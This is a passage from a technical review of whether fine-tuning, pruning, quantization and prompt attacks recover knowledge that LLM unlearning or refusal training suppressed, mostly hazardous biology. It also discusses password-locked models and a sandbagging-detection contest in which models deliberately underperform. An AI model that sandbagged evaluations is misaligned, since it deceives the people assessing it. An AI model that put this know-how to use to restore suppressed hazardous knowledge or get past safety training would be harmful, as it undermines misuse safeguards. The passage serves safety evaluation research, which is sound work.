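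Other texts worked less well. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. Gibberish can't teach a name, so even this small effect suggests that almost any further training can weaken the suppression a little. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names syntax in its subtitle as the hidden driver of unlearning failures. If the form of the sentences matters more than their subject, the text is probably not supplying the facts.

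The biology experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to the real concern but less conclusive. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related topics and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge, making sure that none directly answered a test question. GPT-4 then rated the models' written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Three unlearning methods, applied with LoRA, lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on the public material raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20.

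These ratings measure how relevant and useful an answer looks, not whether it is correct. The unlearned models often wrote broken text, so regaining fluency alone would improve their ratings. The results for RMU also depended on the test. Multiple-choice accuracy was easy to recover, but the researchers could not get the model to complete sentences with the removed information.

### Changes that use no training text

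An evaluator can avoid the objection by altering the weights without training, for example by pruning, which sets some of them to zero. Che and colleagues pruned the lowest-scoring 15% of weights using a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activations it acts on. A weight of 0.5 that acts on activations of about 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 that acts on activations of about 2 scores 0.2. Wanda deletes the larger weight first because it contributes less to the result.

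Wanda, the pruning method, needs sample text to measure activations, and the paper lists 64 biology exam questions as the data for its attacks other than fine-tuning. But Wanda uses only the size of the activations, not the correct answers, so any accuracy that returns must come from the remaining weights. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning recovered more than pruning did. The weight deletions by Łucki and colleagues are also evidence of recovery. They used hazardous text to choose which weights to delete, but deleting weights could not teach the models anything new.

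Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. The simplest version rounds every weight $w$ in a block to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

$N$ is the number of bits used to store each weight. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and $N = 4$, the step is $0.8/8 = 0.1$. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers.

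Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The unlearning methods were versions of gradient ascent and NPO, some with a loss term to protect other abilities. Models trained with that term still showed 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. In one case the figure rose from 13% to 89%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

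The rounding result is perhaps the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place, since rounding uses only the model's weights. However, the news articles and novels differ greatly from hazardous biology, and other methods may respond differently. A model whose score stays low after rounding may also still have the knowledge, because unlearning may have moved its weights by more than one rounding step.

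### Models with a deliberately locked ability

Nobody knows for certain how much knowledge is left in most unlearned models. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and an evaluator without the password tries to reach that score.

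The locked model in the coding task had seven billion weights and was trained to imitate one with about a billion. Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on this and other tasks with long answers. One solution cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have recovered an ability it already had. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution.

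After training on 512 examples from one subject, the models usually did well on the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock a model without any good examples, by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. This failed when the locked model almost never got an answer right, as happened in mathematics when it had been trained to imitate the weakest model.

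Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind made with circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning unlocked the tougher models. They recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the necessary access.

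*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team made models that deliberately underperformed and another tried to identify them. Training on one correct demonstration from the same kind of task restored every underperforming model's full performance. But the second team classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once it could train them. A large improvement after training was a useful sign of a hidden ability, but it could cause false alarms, because training can also improve a model that isn't underperforming on purpose.

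A password lock is also an easier case than a real safeguard. It hides an ability that the model still uses whenever the password appears, whereas unlearning tries to make the knowledge unusable in every context. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. They warn that the hidden abilities may be unusually prominent because they had trained the models to perform well on those exact tasks. The results with locked models show that a little fine-tuning can release an existing ability, but other gains after fine-tuning could still come from new learning.

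### The control an evaluator should run

The most direct check is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge. Let $a_u$ and $a_u'$ be the unlearned model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and $a_n$ and $a_n'$ the same for the model that never knew. The gain that teaching does not explain is then roughly

$$(a_u' - a_u) - (a_n' - a_n).$$

In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's test score from 26% to 60% and the control's from 25% to 32%. The control's 7-point gain reflects what it learned from the fine-tuning text, including any help with the test format. Subtracting this from the unlearned model's 34-point gain leaves 27 points as evidence of recovery.

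The subtraction is valid only if both models learn new facts equally fast. The unlearned model may learn faster than the control if it kept enough background in biology, or more slowly if unlearning damaged it badly. An evaluator should match the two models as closely as possible in size, training data and general ability, and fine-tune both on the same texts with the same learning rate and number of steps.

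The ideal control is a copy of the model retrained without the forget set, but this costs too much, as Shankar and colleagues note. A model whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data can take its place, if one of similar ability exists. Otherwise, an evaluator can test the procedure on invented facts, though the birthday experiment suggests that these may be easier to remove than facts from the main training. Fine-tuning the original model takes little compute and shows whether the fine-tuning text teaches it answers it didn't already know.

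Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report how much information an attack could have put into the model. They suggest testing more than one answer format as well. When they fine-tuned unlearned models and scored them by the letter they chose, accuracy on WMDP-Bio tended to return to its original level. When they scored the probability of each answer's full text, the recovery was weaker, especially for models unlearned with NPO. Some of the gain on a multiple-choice test may therefore be a recovered ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

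### When the distinction matters less

Someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it cares about the total effort and expense of making it useful, whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it. This includes finding the texts, paying for the computation and having the skill to do the training. If 64 excerpts from biology papers and 16 training steps are enough, unlearning offers little protection, even if the papers supplied every answer. An evaluator judging this risk should compare that effort and expense with the alternatives, such as using another model that never went through unlearning. Deeb and Roger also separate the two questions, treating the difficulty of making a model useful again as a different measurement from the information left in its weights.

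How much work an attacker has to do still depends on whether fine-tuning recovers the knowledge or teaches it anew. If training on harmless text recovers it, the attacker doesn't need to find the hazardous papers or even know which facts are missing. Teaching it anew requires collecting material on each subject, so the work grows with the amount of knowledge the attacker wants.

The distinction matters much more for a closed model that offers no fine-tuning, because its answers can contain only knowledge that remains in its weights or that users supply in the prompt.

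## Why small weight changes are enough

A model's main training takes an enormous number of updates, yet in the experiments of Che and colleagues a single update restored over half of the accuracy that most unlearning methods had removed. This makes sense if unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and changes only something the model needs in order to use it. Shankar and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path, rather than back along the path of the original training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

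### A gate in front of stored knowledge

An invented model with two numbers illustrates the idea. It chooses between two answers, and its probability of choosing the right one is

$$p = \sigma(g \cdot k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $k$ is how strongly the model has stored a fact, and $g$ is a gate that it uses for many facts. With $g = 1$ and $k = 5$, the model is right 99% of the time. If either number is set to 0, the model can only guess ($p = 0.50$), so testing its answers cannot show which number changed.

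Fine-tuning on the right answer lowers the loss $-\ln p$, whose gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -(1-p)\,k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = -(1-p)\,g.$$

Suppose unlearning has set $g$ to 0 and left $k$ at 5. The gradient for $g$ is $-0.5 \times 5 = -2.5$, so one step at a learning rate of 0.2 moves the gate to 0.5. The probability rises from 0.50 to $\sigma(2.5) = 0.92$. If unlearning has instead erased the fact, so that $g = 1$ and $k = 0$, the same step moves $k$ only to 0.1, and the probability rises to 0.525. This model takes 24 steps to exceed the probability that the gated model reached in one.

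Because all the facts share one gate, reopening it for one fact reopens it for the others. The probability of a correct answer on a second fact with $k = 4$ rises from 0.50 to $\sigma(0.5 \times 4) = 0.88$, even though that fact was not in the training text. If the model had really erased the second fact, $k$ would still be 0 and the model would still be guessing, whatever the gate's value. Deeb and Roger found this kind of recovery when they retrained on some facts and tested on others.

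Fine-tuning on harmless text can also open the gate if unlearning closed it on harmless facts as well. One step on a harmless fact with $k = 3$ moves the gate to 0.3 and raises the hazardous fact to 0.82. Ataee and Triantafillou's measurements of RMU suggest that real unlearning does affect harmless facts.

No real model has a single number that works like $g$. Several groups have looked for something in real networks that behaves like it.

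### One shared mechanism or several

Qian and colleagues proposed the explanation closest to the idea of a gate. They suggest that unlearning adds an inhibitor that suppresses all the unlearned material at once, and that fine-tuning on any part of that material removes the inhibitor.

The first experiments used two very small models. One had 145 weights and learned to recognise clusters of points on a plane. After it had unlearned two groups of clusters, A and B, retraining on B alone raised its accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. The other was a one-layer language model with 4,288 weights, which learned how likely each of three letters was to follow another. Its accuracy on A fell from 91% to 33% after unlearning, then rose to 76% after retraining on B.

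If one shared inhibitor explains this, giving A and B separate inhibitors should stop the recovery from spreading. To test this, Qian and colleagues made the models unlearn A while still practising B, so that whatever suppressed A could not also suppress B. The models then unlearned both. After that, retraining on B brought A back only to 30% in the plane task and 51% in the letter task.

The account also implies that the protection may work in only one direction, because retraining on A could remove both A's own inhibitor and one that A shares with B. This happened in the plane task, where retraining on A still brought B back to 96%. It also happened in the staged RMU experiment on Zephyr-7B, where retraining on the second group of WMDP questions raised accuracy to 50% on the third group but only to 31% on the first. With SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, the protection was more even between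 the two directions.

Nobody has located an inhibitor in Zephyr-7B, so the evidence there is indirect. Qian and colleagues came closer to locating one in the letter model by moving the attention weights, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens, from the staged model into the ordinarily unlearned one. Retraining on B then restored A to 52% instead of 75%.

The plane model suggests that a "shared mechanism" could be many weights that two subjects have in common, which can have the same effect as one switch. The model contains no switch. Each weight responds to a patch of the plane, and the patches overlap, so retraining on B raised weights that A also used. When the researchers kept the groups further apart, much less of A came back.

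### The directions that unlearning changes

A model's activations at one layer may consist of thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between tokens lies along a few directions. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to study where unlearning changes a model and which of those changes fine-tuning undoes.

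For each direction $v_k$, they measured its share of the total change and how much of that change fine-tuning reversed:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_0,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets give the component along $v_k$. The activations are $h_0$ in the original model, $h_u$ after unlearning and $h_r$ after fine-tuning. If unlearning moved a component from 10 to 2 and fine-tuning brought it back to 9.4, the recovery is $7.4/8$, or 93%.

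In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning cybersecurity questions mostly changed the few directions with the greatest variance. Fine-tuning often reversed over 90% of the change along these directions, but much less along directions with less variance. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, with full fine-tuning and LoRA, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with an approximate formula. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along a direction, $T$ the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ a constant, then

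$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.3 for a major direction and 0.003 for a minor one, ten steps reverse 95% of the change along the major direction and 3% along the minor one. Reversing 95% along the minor direction would take 1,000 steps. The derivation treats the model as linear near its original weights and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set. The second assumption is more realistic for an attacker who has related text than for one who has only Wikipedia articles.

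The measurements alone are weak evidence about the minor directions, because unlearning had barely changed them and the recovery figure there divides one small number by another. Xiao and colleagues ran a better test by forcing unlearning away from the major directions. They used a method that already avoided some shared directions, and compared the result with avoiding the same number of middling or random directions. After fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions was 31.6% when they avoided the major directions, 36.9% for middling ones and 37.6% for random ones. On biology, it was 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. Both results favour the explanation, but the held-out sets contained only about 41 and 29 questions, so the biology difference is roughly one question.

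### When the change does not reverse

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which fine-tuning stops reversing unlearning. They made Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearn research abstracts and code, through either one request or a long series of requests, and then briefly fine-tuned it. They ran similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics problems.

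They compared the activations of the original and changed models in several ways. One was the cosine similarity between the two models' main directions of variation. Another was the mean PCA distance, which measures how far a layer's activations moved within the plane of the original model's two main directions, averaged over the layers. They also estimated how sensitive the loss was to each weight.

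After a single unlearning request, the main directions in Yi-6B had barely turned, and fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. The table shows the results after 100 requests with gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% at the start. The fine-tuning used the forget set itself.

| Learning rate in unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Distance after unlearning | Distance after fine-tuning |
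|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but two of them recovered completely. Xu and colleagues point out that a small change near a model's output can wreck its answers while leaving the earlier processing intact. Larger changes in many layers compound instead of simply adding up. If two layers each multiply a signal by 1, raising both factors by 1% gives 1.0201, almost the same as the 1.02 from adding the separate effects. Doubling both factors gives 4, while adding the separate effects would give 3.

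Before any fine-tuning, the distance distinguished the unrecoverable model more clearly than accuracy alone did. But the learning rate, which was at least six times as high as in the other two runs, would have identified it just as well. The unrecoverable model had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep, so its unlearning was not successful.

Xu and colleagues came closer to irreversible forgetting with a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retained material raised it only to 46.9%. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. The distance before fine-tuning was 11.8, about the same as in the gradient-ascent model that recovered completely, so distances are not comparable across methods and fine-tuning texts. They fine-tuned only on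 retained or unrelated text in this experiment, so they call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible".

### Which weights the fine-tuning text can reach

The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If that activation is zero throughout a text, fine-tuning on the text cannot change the weight. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used this fact to build a predictor in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They reasoned that unlearning should last longer if it changes weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, because fine-tuning on harmless text will mostly not change those weights.

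For each weight $W_{ij}$, they multiply its size by the ratio of the activations $x_j$ that it receives from the two sets:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}}}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{retain}}}{x_j^{\text{forget}}}.$$

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) A weight of 0.5 that receives activations of 4 from the forget set and 1 from the retain set has $F = 2$ and $R = 0.125$. If $D$ contains the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the forget-retain alignment gap is

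$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

Computing this takes 25 seconds for a model with one billion weights, while the researchers' shortest fine-tuning attack took about half an hour.

The researchers compared FRAG with a simpler predictor, the total distance that unlearning had moved the weights. They tested 30 versions of Llama-3.2, with one or three billion weights, that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictitious authors. They fine-tuned each model on both the forget and retain sets, then measured how much easier it had become to make the model complete an answer from a short opening. The rank correlation with this recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the six models made with the researchers' own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

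The distance a model's weights move does not reliably show how much knowledge was removed. In a control test, random noise moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B nearly as far as the pruning method did but removed almost none of the model's cybersecurity knowledge. Fine-tuning therefore had almost nothing to recover, and accuracy on cybersecurity questions did not rise. The FRAG score was 0.39 for the noisy model and 9.20 for the pruned one.

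The score is much less informative about the methods most people use. GradDiff, NPO and RMU change weights throughout the layers they train, and all score close to zero. Chen and colleagues' averages even put this group in the wrong order, since RMU scored highest on both models but also recovered the most. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.74, although the correlation uses individual models, not averages. Chen and colleagues say the score separates selective from widespread changes far better than it ranks widespread ones.

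### The sharp-minimum explanation

Unlearning minimises a loss that is low when the model predicts the forget set badly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, argue that ordinary methods end in a sharp minimum of this loss, where a small move in any of many directions undoes the result. The remedy they propose is to minimise the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the weights,

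$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_F(w + \delta) \;\approx\; L_F(w) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_F(w)\rVert,$$

where $L_F$ is the unlearning loss. Training then favours weights whose surroundings are flat.

As direct evidence, they plotted how a Zephyr-7B model's ordinary prediction loss on the forget set changed when they moved its weights along two random directions after unlearning with NPO. The loss formed a narrow peak around the unlearned weights, and a broader one after any of five smoothing techniques. They don't report a number for the sharpness of the peaks. With seven billion weights, the loss along two random directions may also be a poor guide to the loss along the direction that fine-tuning takes.

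The smoothing experiments are better evidence. All five smoothing techniques reduced recovery. With the best technique, one pass over 20 forget-set texts raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 26% to 30%, compared with 43% for ordinary NPO. With 60 texts, accuracy reached 55% with smoothing and 63% with ordinary NPO, so smoothing mostly delayed the recovery.

Training for flatness does not always help unlearning. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers and proved, for a simple two-layer network, that training for flatness loses its usual protection against memorising noise when the task is to forget. Their best method split the network in two, seeking flatness for the retained images and maximising sharpness for the forgotten ones. They judged forgetting partly by whether an attacker could tell that an image had been in the training data. A model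 can do well on that test and still relearn quickly, so their result limits the sharp-minimum explanation but does not refute it.

### Where the explanations meet and where they conflict

The gate example has a sharp minimum built in. Curvature measures how quickly a slope changes, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the gate is $k^2 p(1-p)$. At $g = 0$ and $k = 5$, this is 6.25. For the erased fact, the curvature with respect to $k$ is only 0.25. With the gate held at 0, only shrinking $k$ can reduce the gate's curvature, and that means removing the knowledge.

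Curvature also links sharpness to the account of major and minor directions. Xiao and colleagues use a simple quadratic model in which $T$ steps of fine-tuning at learning rate $\eta$ leave a fraction $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ of the unlearning change along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. After 16 steps, 19% remains if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, and 98% if it is 0.001. Both accounts therefore imply that unlearning fails quickly when it relies on directions along which fine-tuning moves fast. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about individual weights. Their reasoning fits Xu and colleagues' nearly irreversible case, where unlearning changed selected weights and the fine-tuning text was unrelated to those weights.

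The accounts differ on large changes. According to the formula of Xiao and colleagues, fine-tuning reverses the same share of a change whatever the change's size, and it easily reverses changes along the main directions. Xu and colleagues measured distance along those directions. Fine-tuning removed 78% and 88% of that distance at the two lower learning rates but only 21% at the highest. The formula probably fails at the highest rate because it assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values.

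They also disagree about what a developer should change. Xiao and colleagues ran their own test of smoothing, using a much longer attack than Fan and colleagues had. Smoothing did not help NPO on cybersecurity, where accuracy after fine-tuning was 57.7% with it and 57.1% without, but it did help some other methods. In direct comparisons, smoothing did better than avoiding the major directions in some cases and worse in others.

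Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Unlearning* that less knowledge came back under fine-tuning when they changed how the optimiser turns a gradient into an update. They kept the usual unlearning losses and changed only this step, treating each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every weight separately. In its ideal form, their update moves a matrix equally far along each of the gradient's directions, even if the gradient is 100 times as strong along one as along another. This would spread the change beyond a few dominant directions, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. But the directions in a gradient are not the same as those in the activations, and the result could also have other explanations.

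Most of this evidence comes from models the researchers already knew to be fragile. Qian and colleagues went further by deriving a new procedure from their hypothesis and finding the uneven protection that the hypothesis implied. Xiao and colleagues did something similar by changing which directions unlearning avoided. Only Chen and colleagues tested a numerical score across several methods designed by other groups, and that score fails to rank the most common ones. The sharp-minimum account includes no number for ranking a new method. A stricter test would be to calculate each group's measure for unlearning methods published later, record the predictions and only then run the fine-tuning attacks. None of these studies included such a test, so an evaluator still has to fine-tune a model to find out how well its unlearning holds.

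## Whether tampering results predict attacks made with prompts

For a closed model that users cannot fine-tune, a tampering test is useful only if its results predict what attackers can extract with prompts, including prompts nobody has written yet.

Evaluators can't test a model against attacks that don't exist yet, so Che and colleagues held out their five prompt attacks to stand in for unforeseen ones. They asked how well an evaluator who had run only the tampering attacks could have predicted the results of the prompt attacks.

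They conclude that some tampering attacks correlate with prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate, meaning one rarely lower than what prompts achieve. An attack can have either property without the other. Suppose prompts raise the scores of three models by 2, 5 and 9 points. A tampering attack that raises them by 1, 3 and 5 points ranks the models correctly but underestimates every one. An attack that raises them by 40, 35 and 30 points gives a cautious estimate for all three but ranks them backwards.

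### Eleven attacks and three components

Che's group made a table with a row for each of the 65 unlearned models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. Each entry is the number of points that attack added to that model's WMDP-Bio accuracy. They applied principal component analysis to see how much the columns overlap. If one attack always raised accuracy by exactly twice as much as another, a single component would describe both columns, and an evaluator would learn nothing new from running the second attack.

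Before the analysis, Che and colleagues subtracted the average from each column and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. The analysis squares deviations from the average, so each model's deviations count in proportion to its score. The same deviation counts about 11 times as much for the best representation rerouting (RR) model, which scored 0.96, as for the best TAR model, which scored 0.09. This weighting keeps models that unlearning had broken from dominating the result.

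Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and varied equally, three components would have accounted for $3/11$, or 27%. Che and colleagues take the result as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the attacks have related effects, because some attacks' results varied much more than others'. The researchers describe centring the columns but not rescaling them, and fine-tuning changed accuracy far more than prompts did. If two fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 12 points, the other nine had one of 3 points, and the results of all eleven were uncorrelated, the total variance would be $2 \times 144 + 9 \times 9 = 369$, and three components would still account for $(144 + 144 + 9)/369$, or 80%, of it. These standard deviations are invented, but the first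 component in the real data separates the two attacks that fine-tune on biology text from the rest.

Any two prompt attacks correlated at between 0.78 and 0.97 across the models, so the results of one are a good guide to the results of the others. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly and less consistently, both with each other and with prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled activation perturbations. The grouping placed pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text next to the prompt attacks that do not use gradients.

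### The attacks that track prompts

For each model, the researchers compared the gain from each tampering attack with the gain from the best of five prompt attacks. The gains from four kinds of tampering correlated positively with the gains from prompts: perturbing the embedding layer, perturbing layer 5, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Casper singled out pruning as a numerical proxy that evaluators could use for attacks they don't know about.

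A plausible reason is that these attacks are mild. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text disrupt the suppression without teaching the model any biology, and a prompt also has to get around the suppression without teaching any. The results of all three may therefore reflect how easily the suppression fails. Fine-tuning on biology papers is powerful enough to undo both weak and strong suppression, so it distinguishes between them less well.

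The correlation could also arise because the 65 models range from barely changed to heavily unlearned, and a model that has lost little accuracy has little to regain. Suppose prompts always restore a quarter of the lost accuracy and pruning always restores three quarters. A model that lost 10 points would regain 2.5 with prompts and 7.5 with pruning, and one that lost 40 would regain 10 and 30. The two attacks would correlate perfectly, but the evaluator would learn from pruning only how much accuracy each model had lost, which was already known. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this effect because lightly unlearned models count for less, but it does not remove it. Comparing the share of lost accuracy that each attack restored would be a cleaner test.

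Many of the gains from prompt attacks are also too small to rank. Among the best models from the eight methods, five gained only one or two points from the strongest prompt attack, and the standard error of a single score is more than one point.

### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

The evidence for the second claim is that on 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one with LoRA and one on all the weights, did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che's group averaged the fine-tuning results over hazardous and harmless biology texts and, unless they noted otherwise, reported the mean for each gradient-guided prompt search. A real attacker would keep the best result of either kind rather than an average.

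The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and for the best model from each unlearning method. The tampering column covers all six tampering attacks.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
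| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The study calls the fine-tuning result an upper bound on what prompts achieve in some passages and a conservative estimate in others. The second description is right, because an upper bound has no exceptions. The introduction also mistakenly says that fine-tuning conservatively over-estimates a model's *robustness* to held-out prompt attacks, when the results show that it tends to over-estimate *vulnerability*.

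The original model, in the first row of the table, was not one of the 65 and is a separate exception. The best prompt attack on it scored 0.75, and the best tampering attack scored 0.71. This is not very surprising, because nobody had suppressed anything in this model. Fine-tuning had nothing to restore, while the prompt searches could still find text that helped with this kind of exam. The cautious estimate seems to depend on the model having a suppressed ability that tampering can restore. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model has such an ability can't assume that fine-tuning will beat prompt attacks.

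If the 65 models were independent, one exception would rule out a failure rate above about 7% with 95% confidence. But 64 of the models are checkpoints from eight training processes, and all 65 descend from the same base model. If only the eight processes count as independent cases, the failure rate could be as high as 31% even with no exceptions. For this reason, Che and colleagues attach no formal test to their $p$ values.

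### A secret attack and a different exam

The five prompt attacks were public, and everyone on the project knew them. For a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute contributed its own prompt attack. The co-authors who worked with the institute knew how it worked, but the others had no access to it, which made the test closer to a developer facing an unforeseen attack.

Both claims held up against the secret attack, but less well than before. The correlations were weaker, and only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still tracked the prompt results clearly. Fine-tuning matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models and did worse on five, whereas it had done worse than the best of five familiar attacks on only one. This is only one attack, but the drop is consistent with tampering results predicting unfamiliar attacks less well than familiar ones.

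Che and colleagues then changed the test instead of the attack, using the institute's own biology test. Scores on it partly track WMDP-Bio scores, so any tampering attack that predicts one would partly predict the other. To remove this overlap, they fitted a line that predicts the institute's score from the WMDP-Bio score and kept only the errors. If the line predicts 50 for a model that scores 56, the error is 6. They then checked whether a model's gain under tampering, measured on WMDP-Bio, predicted those errors.

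Tampering results on one task mostly did not predict results on other tasks. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were again the exceptions, and the other correlations were weak. The researchers conclude that evaluators can learn about new attacks from tampering, but not necessarily about new tasks. This seriously limits what regulators can learn from the tests, because they worry about misuse in general and WMDP-Bio covers only one set of biology questions. A tampering test on one subject therefore shouldn't replace a test on another.

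### What tampering adds to a forecast

Prompt attacks predict one another well, so a tampering attack is useful for forecasting only if it improves the predictions that prompt attacks already give. Che and colleagues tested this with linear regression, using the results of a few attacks on a model to predict the best result that any of six prompt attacks would achieve on it. The six included the institute's secret attack.

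They fitted each regression to models from all the unlearning methods but one and tested it on the method left out. A real evaluator would be in much the same position when a developer submits a model trained in an unfamiliar way. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \hat s_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \mu_{\text{train}})^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the true value for model $i$, $\hat s_i$ is the predicted value, and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the average over the models used for fitting. The score is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are only as accurate as always guessing $\mu_{\text{train}}$.

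With three attacks as predictors, the best combination of prompt attacks reached 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks as well raised the best result to 0.82, which reduced the unexplained part by about a fifth, from 0.23 to 0.18.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Each figure is the best over all the combinations tried. The researchers set aside one prompt attack at a time, which left five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The five prompt attacks yield 10 sets of three, while all eleven attacks yield 165, including the original 10. The larger pool could therefore never do worse, and some of the improvement may be due to chance because more sets were tried. On the other hand, the target was the best result among all six prompt attacks, including those that served as predictors. This favored prompt attacks, but adding tampering attacks still improved the predictions.

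When the researchers predicted the result of each prompt attack and averaged the scores, tampering results did not consistently improve the predictions. They suggest that prompt attacks predict each other's typical results best because they work in similar ways, while tampering works differently and helps predict the extremes. This explanation fits the correlations, though a gain of 0.05 is weak evidence for it. If it is right, tampering is useful for safety evaluation, which is mostly about the extremes.

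### Nine models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues also tested whether the same patterns appear with refusal training, which is far more common than unlearning in products people use. They repeated the analysis on their nine ready-made models, scoring compliance from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model its developer had trained to comply with everything. It started at 0.90 and, like the original model in the biology experiment, had no suppressed behaviour left to restore, so more training on compliant answers could hardly help.

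The researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks here, which they attributed to having only nine models. That explanation is reasonable, because with nine models a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can produce at most eight components, so a high percentage is less meaningful than it was with 65 models.

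They also tried Cascade, a proprietary attack from the company Haize Labs that uses several messages, while the other prompt attacks used only one. Cascade was stronger than fine-tuning. On a model trained to refuse through latent adversarial training, the best single-message prompt attack raised compliance by 0.09, fine-tuning by 0.21 and Cascade by 0.43. On the refusal version of TAR, the figures were 0.05, 0.26 and 0.38.

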